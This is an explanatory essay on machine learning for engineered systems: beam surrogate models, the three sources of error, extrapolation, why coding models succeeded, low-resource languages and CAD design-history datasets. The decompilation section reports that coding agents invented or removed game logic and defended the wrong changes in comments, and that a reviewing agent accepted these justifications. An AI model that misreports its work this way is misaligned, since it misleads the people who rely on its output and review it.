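# Where machine learning succeeds and fails at modelling engineered systems, and why it needs so much data

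## What does it mean for a machine to learn an engineered system?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which a program gets its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Its main tool today is the neural network, a mathematical function with between a few dozen and trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Engineers have tried neural networks on most kinds of things that people design, including program code, machine parts, car bodies, chips and databases, with very uneven results. AI models now write a great deal of working software, but a network that predicts the airflow around cars can be badly wrong about a shape unlike those it learned from. Explaining this unevenness requires distinguishing the several jobs that the phrase "learning a system" covers.

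### Function approximation

A beam will do as an example. Fix one end of a bar in a wall and hang a weight from the other; engineers call this a cantilever. DoITPoMS's *Beam deflections from applied bending moments*, a teaching page on materials science, derives how far the tip drops. At a distance x from the wall, a load F on a beam of length L exerts a bending moment F(L − x). The curvature of the beam at that point is the moment divided by EI, where E measures the stiffness of the material and I depends on the shape of the cross-section. Integrating twice, with no slope and no drop at the wall, gives a tip deflection δ = FL³/(3EI). For a rectangular bar of width b and depth d, a lab sheet for architecture students, the University of Michigan's *Deflection*, supplies I = bd³/12, so that

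δ = 4FL³/(Ebd³).

A steel bar 2 m long, 50 mm wide and 100 mm deep drops about 3.2 mm under a load of 1,000 newtons. At twice the length it drops eight times as far, 25.6 mm.

Suppose nobody knew the formula, but someone had measured a few thousand beams. Function approximation means fitting an adjustable model to such examples so that it predicts the output for new inputs. The true mapping from load and dimensions to deflection is called the target function. If the model is a neural network, training starts with random parameters. The training program computes the network's output for each measured beam, squares the difference from the measurement, and averages these squares over all the examples. It then changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the average, and repeats the process many thousands of times. This procedure is called gradient descent. The trained network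 is also a formula for deflection, but it is too complicated for a person to read.

This would be wasted effort for a plain bar, but it becomes useful when the textbook formula fails. *Neural Network Training Using $\ell_1$-Regularization and Bi-fidelity Data* (2021) studies a 50-metre cantilever made of several materials, with five round holes through its web. Simple beam theory ignores the holes, so the accurate examples have to come from finite-element simulation, which divides the structure into small pieces and solves for all of them together. The network predicts the tip deflection from the load and the stiffness of the materials. Engineers call such a network a surrogate model, meaning a fast learned substitute for a slow simulation or experiment.

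### What counts as engineered, and what counts as learning it

An engineered domain is a class of systems or artefacts whose form or rules people chose. The boundary is not sharp. Air flows around a car according to physics, but people chose the car's shape. In the beam example, the dependence on the cube of the length comes from physics, but people decided which lengths, sections and grades of steel to make. In a payroll program, people chose the mapping itself, and a different tax law would have produced a different mapping. Human choice can therefore shape the range of inputs, the rule that connects inputs to outputs, or both, and knowledge of physics helps only with rules that come from physics.

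Learning an engineered system can mean any of three tasks. The first is prediction, such as calculating how far a given beam bends. An error of one per cent is usually harmless, because the load and the steel are uncertain by more than that. The second is production, such as designing a beam for a given load and permitted deflection. This has many right answers (a bar 100 mm wide and about 79 mm deep is as stiff as the one above), so comparing a design with a single stored answer is a poor test, and somebody or something has to check whether the design works. The third and most demanding is replacement, in which the network takes over the system's job, such as that of a calculator or a database. A database that returns the wrong record once in a hundred lookups is broken, although a one per cent error would be fine for a surrogate.

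### Three sources of error

When a fitted model predicts badly, the cause can lie in the family of functions, in the examples or in the training. Learning theory long worked with the first two. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, added the last. Write E(f) for the average error of a predictor f over all the cases that might come up. Let f\* be the best predictor possible, f_F the best one within the family that the network can represent, f_n the member of that family that best fits the n examples, and f̃_n the one that training actually returns. Then, averaging over the random draw of examples,

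E(f̃_n) − E(f\*) = [E(f_F) − E(f\*)] + [E(f_n) − E(f_F)] + [E(f̃_n) − E(f_n)].

The brackets hold the approximation error, the estimation error and the optimisation error, in that order.

The steel bar gives a simple example of approximation error. If only the length varies, from 0 to 2 m, and the predictor must be a straight line, the best line gives a deflection of 2.24 mm at full length instead of 3.2 mm. It also predicts that bars shorter than about 44 cm bend upwards. More data would not help, because deflection grows with the cube of the length and a straight line cannot match that curve.

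Estimation error arises when the examples don't identify the right function. Suppose a workshop stocks square and flat bars, but the few that somebody measured all happened to be square. Because b equals d in a square bar, d⁴ and b⁴ fit the measurements as exactly as the true factor, bd³. For the flat bar above, the formula with bd³ predicts 3.2 mm, the one with d⁴ predicts 1.6 mm and the one with b⁴ predicts 25.6 mm. A larger sample that included some flat bars would rule out the two wrong formulas.

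Optimisation error is what remains when the family contains a good function, the examples identify it, and gradient descent still stops somewhere else.

Reducing one of these errors can increase another. Bottou and Bousquet note that a larger family lowers the approximation error but raises the estimation error, while more examples lower the estimation error but take more computing time. When computing time is the main limit, less precise optimisation can be the better choice. Of the four training methods they analysed, those that update the parameters from one random example at a time were the worst at minimising the error on the training data but the best at predicting new cases. That analysis covers models much simpler than deep networks. For deep networks, *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes many analyses that assume the optimisation error is zero,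 and some newer ones that bound all three errors together but require a special architecture and training procedure. With an ordinary network, engineers mostly have to find out which error is to blame by enlarging the network, adding data or training for longer, and seeing which helps.

### What the universal approximation theorem promises

People sometimes argue that a neural network can learn anything because of a theorem that George Cybenko proved in 1989. In the version that Berzal (2026), in *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models*, gives, one takes any continuous function f of n inputs, each between 0 and 1, and any tolerance ε above zero. Then there is a finite sum

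G(x) = Σⱼ αⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

that stays within ε of f(x) for every x in that range. Each term is one artificial neuron. It weights the inputs by wⱼ, adds a constant bⱼ, passes the result through a fixed S-shaped function σ and scales the output by αⱼ. A later theorem of Moshe Leshno and colleagues widened the choice of σ to any continuous function that is not a polynomial. The exclusion makes sense: a sum of quadratics is a quadratic, however many terms it has, so neurons that square their input could never follow the cube in the beam formula.

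The theorem concerns approximation error only. Berzal lists three things it leaves out: how many neurons a given accuracy takes, whether gradient descent will find the right parameters, and whether a network trained on finite data will do well on new cases. Even the number of neurons can mislead as a measure. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) presents a very specific σ for which a network of fixed size can reach any accuracy, and concludes that universal approximation should be interpreted cautiously. That construction moves the difficulty from the number of parameters to the precision with which they must be set. The theorem's guarantee also holds only within a bounded region.

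### The curse of dimensionality

If we know only that a function is fairly smooth, the network size and the number of examples needed to learn it grow exponentially with the number of inputs. This is called the curse of dimensionality. Ten inputs at ten levels each give 10¹⁰ combinations, and a simulator that handled one per second would need 317 years to run them all. Four numbers describe a steel bar and its load, so at the same ten levels there are only 10,000 combinations, which take less than three hours.

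The same arithmetic applies to network size. Jiao and colleagues report a result of Dmitry Yarotsky's that the error of a network with N parameters shrinks roughly as N^(−s/d), where d is the number of inputs and s is the number of derivatives of the target function that stay within fixed bounds. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.1 with ten inputs requires about 10¹⁰ parameters when s = 1 and about 10⁵ when s = 2. Smoothness therefore helps a great deal, but *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that estimates of this general kind remain exponential in d. The number of inputs also depends on how one describes the object. *Visual design intuition* (2021) feeds its network a bitmap of the beam's cross-section instead of a few dimensions. Even a black-and-white picture of 20 by 20 pixels has 400 inputs and some 10¹²⁰ possible values.

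The curse applies to a learner that must be ready for any function at all. Take logarithms in the beam formula and it becomes

log δ = log 4 + log F + 3 log L − log E − log b − 3 log d,

a weighted sum with six unknown numbers, which six exact and suitably varied measurements would determine. Someone who tries weighted sums of logarithms first has an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some functions over others that fit the same examples, and for this target it is the right one. Henry Lin, Max Tegmark and David Rolnick have argued that functions from physics tend to have simple structure of some such kind. Nothing guarantees it for a tax table.

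### Between the examples and beyond them

Practitioners check whether a model has learned more than its examples by fitting it on a training set and measuring its error on a test set held back from training. They can detect a network that has only memorised its examples this way, but not one that fails on inputs unlike both sets, because the test set usually comes from the same source as the training set.

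Interpolation is prediction between known examples, and extrapolation is prediction beyond them. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, compared the two on familiar functions. A network fitted to sin(x) between −π and π had an error of 0.3% there and 155.9% between π and 3π. When they supplied the periodicity themselves, by giving the same architecture sin x and cos x as inputs, the error outside the original interval was also 0.3%. Another network, fitted to x² between 1 and 2, had an error of 1.2% in that interval and 85.1% from 2 to 10.

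The functions x² and 4^(x−1) agree exactly at x = 1 and x = 2 and differ little in between, but at x = 10 one equals 100 and the other 262,144. Aguilar and colleagues prove that when measurement noise is much larger than the difference between two such functions over the measured range, no test on data from that range can reliably tell them apart. Choosing between them requires information beyond those data.

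The tie-breaker is crude in ReLU networks, a common type built from the function max(0, z). These networks consist of flat pieces, and *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes how the outermost piece continues forever past the last example. Suppose that such a network fits the steel bar perfectly up to 2 m and then carries on in a straight line. At 4 m it predicts 12.8 mm, half the true figure, and its output gives no sign that anything has changed. Real surrogates behave similarly. The surrogate in *Machine Learning Surrogate Model for Accelerating InGaAs/GaAs Quantum Well Laser Design* (2026) diverged from its simulator once one layer's thickness left the training range, and beyond 500 nanometres it even predicted a trend in the wrong direction.

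With many inputs, it is harder to say which points lie beyond the training data. A common definition is that they lie outside the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all the training points. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) argues that, by this definition, a new point almost never counts as interpolation once there are more than about 100 inputs. Yet networks with far more inputs than that work well. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that most test points lie inside the hull in the last internal layer of typical networks, and that closeness to the training data tracks accuracy better than the hull does. *A numerical study into neural network surrogate model performance for uncertainty propagation* (2026), which studied heat-flow surrogates, likewise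 found that points outside the hull need not have large errors. Closeness therefore seems more useful than the hull. Inputs that differ in kind from the training data are usually called "out of distribution".

Attempts to predict where networks will work have long focused on this point. Marcus (2018) argued in *Deep Learning* that networks need a lot of data and test cases similar to the training cases. In experiments from 1997 that the paper describes, Marcus had trained small networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers. The networks copied some new even numbers correctly but failed on every odd one. They turned 15 into 14, for example, because the last digit had been 0 in every training number. Programmers discussing the question online a few years later had looser rules of thumb, such as expecting success wherever a simpler method already works or a very similar problem has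 already been solved. Although Marcus's wider suspicion that deep learning was nearing its limits has not held up, the narrower point about training ranges has, at least for networks fitted to a single system.

### Letting a general model use the rules

All of this concerns fitting a network to a system's inputs and outputs. A general model, usually a large language model trained on text and code, can instead write a program that computes the answer, or operate a simulator that engineers already trust.

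In *A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) compared asking a language model for the answer directly with having it write code for a structural simulator. They gave Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, eight problems about the forces at a beam's supports, moved the load along the beam and ran each variant 500 times. On a beam with a support at each end and a single point load, the model's direct answers were right 87.1% of the time on average. With combined loads on an overhanging beam, accuracy fell below 10% in the worst load positions. In one wrong answer the model assumed that the supports shared the load equally, and in another it set up the right equations but made an algebra mistake. When the model wrote simulator code and the system ran it, accuracy passed 99%. Some of the gain came from the prompt,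 which included a complete worked example.

Llama's errors no longer show what general models can calculate. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 calculated that a beam would collapse at 1.68934 times its reference load. The problem assumed the beam was still standing at 1.68951 times the reference load, which is 0.01% higher, and the model rejected that part of the question as having no valid answer.

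A program still has an advantage over a fitted model, however much data the model is fitted to. The formula for the steel bar takes one line of code, needs no measured beams, and is as accurate at 4 m as at 2 m, as long as beam theory holds. But somebody must know the rules or have built the simulator, and a program that calls a slow simulator is also slow, which is why engineers wanted surrogates. A general model can also combine the two approaches by writing a script that runs a simulator a thousand times and fits a network to the results, but that network has the same extrapolation problem as any other fitted network.

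## Why did machine learning succeed with software?

Researchers had evidence that code is unusually easy to predict long before general models could write simulator scripts. *On the Naturalness of Software* (Hindle et al., 2012) proposed that although programming languages allow endless variety, most code is simple and repetitive, like everyday speech, because people write it under deadlines and with limited attention. The paper found that code is even more repetitive than English prose.

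### Measuring predictability

The evidence came from n-gram models, the simplest kind of language model. Such a model splits text into tokens (words, names, brackets and other symbols) and estimates the probability of each token from the n − 1 tokens before it, by counting sequences in a training sample. After "public static void", for instance, a Java programmer very often types "main". The standard score is cross-entropy,

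H = −(1/N) Σᵢ log₂ p(aᵢ | a₁ … aᵢ₋₁),

where a₁ to a_N are the tokens of a text held back from training and p is the probability that the model assigned to each. A score of H bits means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as somebody choosing among 2^H equally likely tokens.

For English, the score was about 10 bits when the model ignored context and just under 8 bits when it used the nine preceding tokens, equivalent to about 1,000 and 250 equally likely choices. The scores for ten Java projects fell similarly but were much lower, with some below 2 bits, or fewer than four choices. Most of the improvement came from the first two or three tokens of context.

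Java's simpler grammar does not fully explain why it is easier to predict than English. Hindle and colleagues trained a model on one Java project and tested it on the other nine. Each project was harder to predict from another project's code than from its own, although the grammar was the same, so part of the regularity must come from local habits such as names and patterns of calls. The within-project scores are somewhat inflated, since a random split of lines can put near-copies in both the training and the test set. But real projects contain such copies, and a programmer's tool can use them.

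These results show how code avoids the curse of dimensionality. A vocabulary of 10,000 tokens allows 10¹² three-token sequences, while the biggest software systems had only about 10⁸ tokens, far too few to include every sequence. Prediction still works because programmers use only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences.

Writing a working program is much harder than predicting code. If a model picked the right token 99% of the time and any wrong token broke the function, it would write a 500-token function correctly only 0.7% of the time. Hindle and colleagues used their model in a code-completion tool, where a programmer could ignore bad suggestions.

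### How much code there is

The largest group of programs in the 2012 study held 41 million tokens, far fewer than modern code models learn from. *COBOL-Coder* (Dau, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that StarCoder2, an openly available code model, was trained on 3.3 to 4.3 trillion tokens of source code, and the DeepSeek-Coder models on about 2 trillion tokens from 87 programming languages. StarCoder2's training data is roughly 100,000 times as large as the 2012 group, although the two studies split text into tokens differently.

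*Deep Learning-based Software Engineering* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 601 papers, suggests that the large amount of public data may be one reason for deep learning's success in software engineering. Besides finished code, open-source developers share requirements, bug reports, patches, test cases and discussions. Much of this material links a problem to its solution, such as a bug report to the patch that fixed the bug, so a model can be trained on examples of how developers solve problems as well as on the finished code.

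### Training on test results

A model that imitates public code also learns to imitate its mistakes. Reinforcement learning instead trains the model to earn rewards for its own attempts. The training system presents a programming task, and the model writes several solutions. A compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, rejects those that break the rules of the language. A test suite then runs the rest and compares their outputs with the expected ones, so no person has to read the code.

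Let p(y) be the probability that the model writes program y for the task, and let R(y) be 1 if y passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. A basic version of the method samples k programs and moves the model's parameters in the direction

Σᵢ (R(yᵢ) − R̄) ∇ log p(yᵢ),

where R̄ is the average reward of the k programs and ∇ log p(yᵢ) is the change in parameters that most raises the probability of writing yᵢ. If two of eight programs pass, R̄ is 0.25. The two successes get a weight of +0.75 and the six failures −0.25, so the model becomes more likely to write programs like the successful ones. Unlike the squared error of a beam surrogate, this reward doesn't depend on resemblance to a stored answer, and an unusual program that works earns as much as a conventional one.

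The method needs some successes to begin with. A model that solves 1% of its attempts will fail all eight about 92% of the time, and it then learns nothing from the task because every weight is zero. At a success rate of 60%, fewer than 2% of batches have all-zero weights. Training on tests therefore builds on an ability that the model has usually learned from existing code. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, credits reinforcement learning with driving the gains in coding and mathematics. It also notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

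### Software agents in late 2026

The best coding systems are now agents, models that read and edit files, run commands and use the results to choose the next step. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures them by the length of the tasks they can finish. A task's length is the average time skilled people take when they complete it successfully. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which METR estimates it succeeds half the time. *Review: Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives horizons of two seconds for GPT-2, 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and nearly two hours for o3. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached about five hours and Opus 4.6 about twelve, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

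METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra expected models to finish tasks that take a person 24 hours by the end of the year, with about a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours.

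The trend is more certain than the individual time horizons. In ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but plausible errors in the human timings could shift a horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. Fithian (2026) also found, in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so the tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 was much easier than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to five hours.

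Older benchmarks no longer distinguish the leading models well. SWE-bench Verified tests whether agents can resolve real issues from popular Python projects. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) lists six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, that scored between 73% and 80% on it. A newer benchmark, SRE-Bench, tests whether agents can analyse compiled programs without the source code. *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of its challenges at the first attempt and 99.2% within four, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, solved 55.9% and 68.7%.

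### Languages with little public code

Programming languages provide a natural experiment on the role of data, because people can express the same task in many languages, some with millions of public projects and others with a few hundred. Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026), in *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, compared nine languages. They included Gleam and MoonBit, two general-purpose languages so new that models had seen almost no code in them. The researchers used the same 736 short tasks in every language, 227 of them from a set of hard problems. Four models attempted each task ten times, and an attempt counted only if the code passed every test. For two of the models, the hard problems gave these results:

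| Language | Public GitHub repositories, July 2025 | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Python | 21,500,000 | 77.7% | 88.9% |
| Java | 18,700,000 | 59.3% | 86.4% |
| R | 981,000 | 55.0% | 80.1% |
| Lua | 517,000 | 65.4% | 69.1% |
| Haskell | 155,000 | 53.8% | 84.0% |
| Julia | 81,000 | 52.4% | 73.2% |
| Racket | 22,200 | 32.3% | 52.1% |
| Gleam | 2,900 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| MoonBit | 400 | 0.9% | 1.1% |

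Performance fell slowly at first as repositories became scarcer, then collapsed on the two new languages, Gleam and MoonBit. Python has about 265 times as many repositories as Julia, but o3-mini scored only 16 percentage points lower on Julia. The counts for Gleam and MoonBit overstate what these models had seen, since their training data ended in October 2023 and only 560 Gleam and 7 MoonBit repositories existed before March 2024. By contrast, *CangjieBench* (2026), a test built around another young language, points out that supposedly scarce languages such as Lua and R have long histories and still appear in training data.

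Similarity between languages probably helps too. GPT-4o did better in Lua than in R despite having fewer examples, and Giagnorio and colleagues suggest that this is because Lua is more like Python. Similarity can't be the only explanation, because o3-mini did better in R on the hard problems. Most failures in Gleam and MoonBit were syntax errors, which made up about two-thirds of failures for GPT-4o and up to 90% for o3-mini in Gleam. In the other languages, apart from Java, syntax typically caused less than a tenth of failures. The models seem to have been able to work out solutions to many of the Gleam and MoonBit problems without being able to write them in valid code. A model could write a MoonBit function for the volume of a cube because the necessary line looks the same in Java.

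A further experiment by Giagnorio and colleagues gives stronger evidence than a comparison of existing languages, which can't rule out other differences between them. They trained open models further on 28.3 million tokens of Gleam and 13.7 million of MoonBit, including documentation. Scores on the hard problems rose from about 1% or less to around 15%. This training can damage a model's ability to follow instructions, so they applied it to a model that hadn't been trained to follow them. They then subtracted that model's original parameters from those of its instruction-following version and added the difference to the newly trained model, which raised scores above 25%. The languages and tests stayed the same, so they can't explain the improvement.

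COBOL, which still runs much of banking and government, is scarce for another reason: companies keep most of it private. Dau and colleagues collected 40,829 public files and used GPT-4o to repair those that did not compile, giving it the compiler's error messages for up to three rounds. This left 31,492 working files containing 38.4 million tokens, about a hundred-thousandth of StarCoder2's training text. GPT-4o solved 16.4% of a common set of short tasks in COBOL, compared with 91.2% of almost the same tasks in Python in a study by Giagnorio and colleagues. A specialised model solved 49.3% of the COBOL tasks after training on the collected files, Java programs that GPT-4o had translated into COBOL, and textbooks and other documentation. It was still much better at reading COBOL than writing it. Dau and colleagues report that up to 83.9% of its translations from COBOL to Java were correct,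 but only 34.9% of those from Java to COBOL.

The languages of industrial controllers, which run factory machinery, raise the same problem. *DSL-Bench* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 18 specialised languages, including Structured Text, a standard controller language, and Verilog, which engineers use to describe chips. On average, 31.4% of the programs passed a syntax check, but only 11.6% did what the task required. Differences between languages accounted for 77% of the variation in correctness, and differences between models for 8%. These figures are weaker evidence about data than Giagnorio and colleagues' results, because each language had its own tasks and could score low because those tasks were harder. The test included only 31 Structured Text tasks and none of the leading closed models.

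### Have newer models closed the gap?

Newer models have closed much of the gap on small problems, provided that they can run their code. But a large gap remains in some unusual languages. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) took 80 short problems that the best models, including GPT-5.4, solved completely in Python, and asked for solutions in five esoteric languages, which people had invented as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck, for example, has eight commands that move along a tape of memory cells. GPT-5.4 never scored above 11.2% in any of the five, even with five rounds of feedback from an interpreter, a program that runs the code directly. Scarce training data isn't the only cause of the low scores, because the inventors of these languages made them awkward on purpose.

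Sharma and colleagues then gave the problems for four of the languages to full agents, which could save files, run code without limit and submit each solution up to three times. GPT-5.4 now solved 99.7% of the problems on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%. Both often avoided writing the unfamiliar language themselves. For Brainfuck, they wrote Python programs that generated the code. In one case, Opus 4.6 wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck directly, which failed, and then a Python generator whose 24,500 bytes of output passed every test.

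GPT-5.4's results in Brainfuck show roughly how much each kind of help contributed. It solved 6.2% of the problems with five rounds of feedback, and 29 of the 80, or 36%, as an agent that had to write Brainfuck directly. When it could write generators in another language, it solved 98.8%. Generators in JavaScript or Rust worked nearly as well as those in Python. The agents could therefore produce programs in Brainfuck, which has little public code, by writing generators in languages that have much more.

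This is encouraging for companies with their own programming languages, but the problems were short exercises such as sorting numbers, and the interpreters cost almost nothing to run. A change to a factory controller or a bank's COBOL system may depend on thousands of lines of private code and on equipment that is unsuitable for an agent's experiments.

### Rebuilding games from finished programs

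A studio compiles a finished game's source code into machine instructions and normally ships only those. Compilation discards most of the names and comments that make code readable. Decompilation is the attempt to recover usable source code from the instructions, and hobbyists do it to find glitches, modify old games or make them run on new computers. In the strictest version, matching decompilation, they write code that the original compiler turns into exactly the same bytes as the published game.

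Until recently, decompiling a game took teams of volunteers years. By October 2026, agents had become so good at it that the hobbyist site decomp.dev announced its closure. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the site's administrator told users AI had broken the community side of the work. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* attributes the agents' success largely to the exact comparison, which lets them keep trying for hours without a person grading the results. It also credits better tools and the volunteers, who had already spent five or six years on many of the games that AI helped to finish.

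*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes a project that began without such a check. For the first month, three agents reconstructed the code of a first-person shooter while a fourth reviewed their work. They covered about 80% of the game, which started, displayed its menu and loaded maps. The code was easy to read, but much of it was wrong. The agents had invented some logic, removed other logic, and replaced simple memory reads with far slower lookups. The reviewing agent often accepted these changes because the other agents had justified them in comments.

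Heumann concluded that the agents had no objective definition of correctness. The team needed an automatic test that compared each reconstructed function with the original and returned a pass or a fail. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies the game as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2*, from 2009, and reports that 83% of its functions now match the original byte for byte. The team also changed models and instructions, so this was not a controlled experiment. Still, the first month is good evidence that readable code and a running game are poor substitutes for a direct comparison.

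### Data, regularity or automatic checks?

Regularity probably explains why a few tens of millions of tokens helped so much, and why knowledge of Python carries over to other languages. But it can't explain the success with software on its own, because models failed almost completely at hard problems in Gleam and MoonBit, which are regular languages with much in common with older ones. Regularity is also the hardest of the three explanations to test, because there is no huge collection of irregular code for comparison.

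The effects of data and checks are hard to separate by comparing existing languages, because developers have the most reason to train models on tests in the most widely used languages, which also tend to have the most data. Giagnorio and colleagues' further training is the best evidence for the effect of data, because it added text but no rewards from tests. Even so, the models still scored well below their own results in Python. The best evidence for checks comes from esoteric languages, where GPT-5.4 went from failing most problems to solving nearly all of them once it could test its work freely. Because those checks took place during use, the result is weaker evidence of how much rewards contributed during training.

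Checks don't help a model that cannot get close to a right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, had the same unlimited access to the interpreter as GPT-5.4 but solved only 5% of the Brainfuck problems. A model therefore seems to need data to gain a partial ability before checks can make that ability dependable.

Training data also seems to be insufficient without an automatic way to check answers. In METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Training text contains plenty of research papers and philosophy, but no program can decide whether a research idea is good. The contrast with coding suggests that automatic checks matter but doesn't prove it, because these tasks may be harder for other reasons, and experts agree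 less about what a good answer looks like.

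## How far has machine learning got with mechanical parts and chips?

Mechanical engineers and chip designers also store their work in files that resemble programs, so a model could in principle learn from those files as it learned from code. But companies publish few of their designs, so the model has much less to learn from. A computer can check new designs more easily in one field than in the other, so comparing the two helps to separate the effect of data from the effect of checking.

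### What a CAD file holds

To model a flat mounting plate in computer-aided design (CAD) software, for example, a designer sketches a 100 by 60 mm rectangle and extrudes it, which means pushing the flat outline out into a solid, in this case 8 mm thick. The designer then sketches a circle near one corner, cuts a hole there, and rounds the upper edges, an operation called a fillet. The order matters because an edge must exist before it can be rounded. The file records each operation, its dimensions and the earlier operations it relies on, and the software replays the whole list whenever someone changes a number.

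The software computes the final shape from this history, usually as a boundary representation (B-rep), which lists the faces, edges and corners and how they join. A B-rep is enough to machine the plate or simulate its strength, but different histories can produce the same B-rep. One designer may have cut the hole "through everything" and another to a depth of 8 mm. Their plates are identical, but if somebody thickens both to 12 mm, the first still has a hole through it while the second has a pit with a floor 4 mm thick.

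A model given only finished shapes cannot determine which history the designer used. The same estimation error occurred with the square steel bars, where several formulas fitted the measurements. Since engineers spend much of their time changing existing parts, researchers mostly want models that produce histories.

### How many histories are public?

Pyatov, Bobrovskikh and colleagues (2026), in *CADFS*, and Ataei, Askari and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-to-CAD*, each present a new collection of design histories and compare it with earlier ones. The main collections are these:

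| Collection | Year | Designs | Operations | Who made the designs |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Fusion 360 Gallery | 2021 | 8,625 | 2 | People |
| DeepCAD | 2021 | 179,000 | 2 | People |
| Omni-CAD | 2024 | 275,000 | 2 | People |
| CAD-Recode | 2025 | 1,000,000 | 2 | A program |
| CADFS | 2026 | 451,000 | 15 | People |
| Zero-to-CAD | 2026 | 999,633 | Many | A language model |

The older collections include only two operations, sketching and extruding, so none of them could represent the rounded upper edges of the mounting plate. They also contain fewer distinct designs than their sizes suggest. Ataei and colleagues note that removing duplicates cuts DeepCAD to 114,985 designs. Finished shapes are easier to find. A collection called ABC has held a million B-reps since 2019, but it doesn't include the steps used to build them.

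Mechanical engineers have no equivalent of GitHub, where programmers share code. According to *Learning From Design Procedure To Generate CAD Programs for Data Augmentation* (Chen, Shu and colleagues, 2025), most CAD data sit in closed systems, scattered across incompatible tools. Companies have good reason to keep them there, since a full design history gives a competitor much of what it needs to copy a product. A hinge maker also gains little from strangers' improvements to its files, whereas the author of a software library may gain a lot.

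Public designs also differ from private ones. Chen, Shu and their co-authors at the Toyota Research Institute compared brackets from commercial products with brackets from the public dataset DeepCAD. The commercial brackets had 83 faces on average and the public ones 21. All of the commercial brackets and none of the public ones had free-form faces, which follow a smooth curve instead of a plane or a cylinder. The inside of a car door is therefore out of distribution for a model trained on public brackets.

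The Toyota group tried to narrow this difference by asking OpenAI's o3 to write programs for brackets that fit against a given curved surface. Of the resulting brackets, 77% had free-form faces, but they had only 27 faces on average. The group cautions that these counts don't measure much of what makes a part good enough for industry, including manufacturing tolerances.

### From two operations to fifteen

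Older collections of CAD models left out fillets because their file formats had no reliable way to specify which edge to round. DeepCAD's format can refer to an earlier operation but not to the edges it created. Python-based formats can refer to "the third edge of the final solid", but after a small change to the design, the third edge may be a different one.

Pyatov and colleagues instead used FeatureScript, the language of the CAD platform Onshape, which can identify an edge by its origin, such as a certain extrusion of a certain corner of a sketch. Onshape lets users publish designs but does not offer them as clean programs. The researchers reconstructed the programs, named the pieces consistently, converted all lengths to millimetres and removed steps that had no effect. They then ran each program and discarded the roughly 15% that failed to reproduce the original part.

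They used the result to train a small model that takes text and images as input, and tested it on about 9,000 designs that included all 15 operations. When given written descriptions, a version trained only on sketches and extrusions produced programs that failed to build 44% of the time. Training on the full set reduced this to 19% and cut the typical distance between the surfaces of the generated and correct parts about 200-fold. With pictures as input, training on the full set again brought the shapes much closer to the originals, but the failure rate rose from 22% to 29%.

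More varied data therefore helped a great deal, and so did rewriting the existing data. In one comparison on simpler designs, the researchers kept the designs and descriptions the same and changed only the code. With Onshape's raw code, 56% of the model's outputs failed to build, versus 10% with the cleaned code. Better descriptions of the same designs also cut the typical error from 0.40 to 0.06 on the researchers' scale.

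The task in these results was easier than designing a part from scratch. Language models wrote the descriptions from the programs, so each description gives the construction step by step, and the model's work is closer to translating than to designing. Some parts also failed badly even though the typical error was small. For a larger model in the same study, the median error was 0.06 but the mean was 7.2, which means that a minority of parts were far from correct.

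### A million designs without real data

Ataei and colleagues at the CAD company Autodesk avoided the shortage of histories by generating them with a language model. They first used gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, to write short descriptions of parts in 65 categories, such as "a mounting bracket with two through-holes". The model then wrote a CAD program in Python for each description, ran it, read any error messages, looked up the documentation and tried again.

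An automatic check kept only programs that produced one connected solid with a positive volume, at least seven faces and no surfaces that cut through each other. The solid also had to export to two standard file formats. Accepted designs took 3.3 attempts on average, and only 22.3% passed at the first attempt. The work took about a week on idle company computers. The model generated 5.6 billion tokens, including drafts that it later corrected. That is a large amount for CAD, but StarCoder2 was trained on roughly 600 times as much source code.

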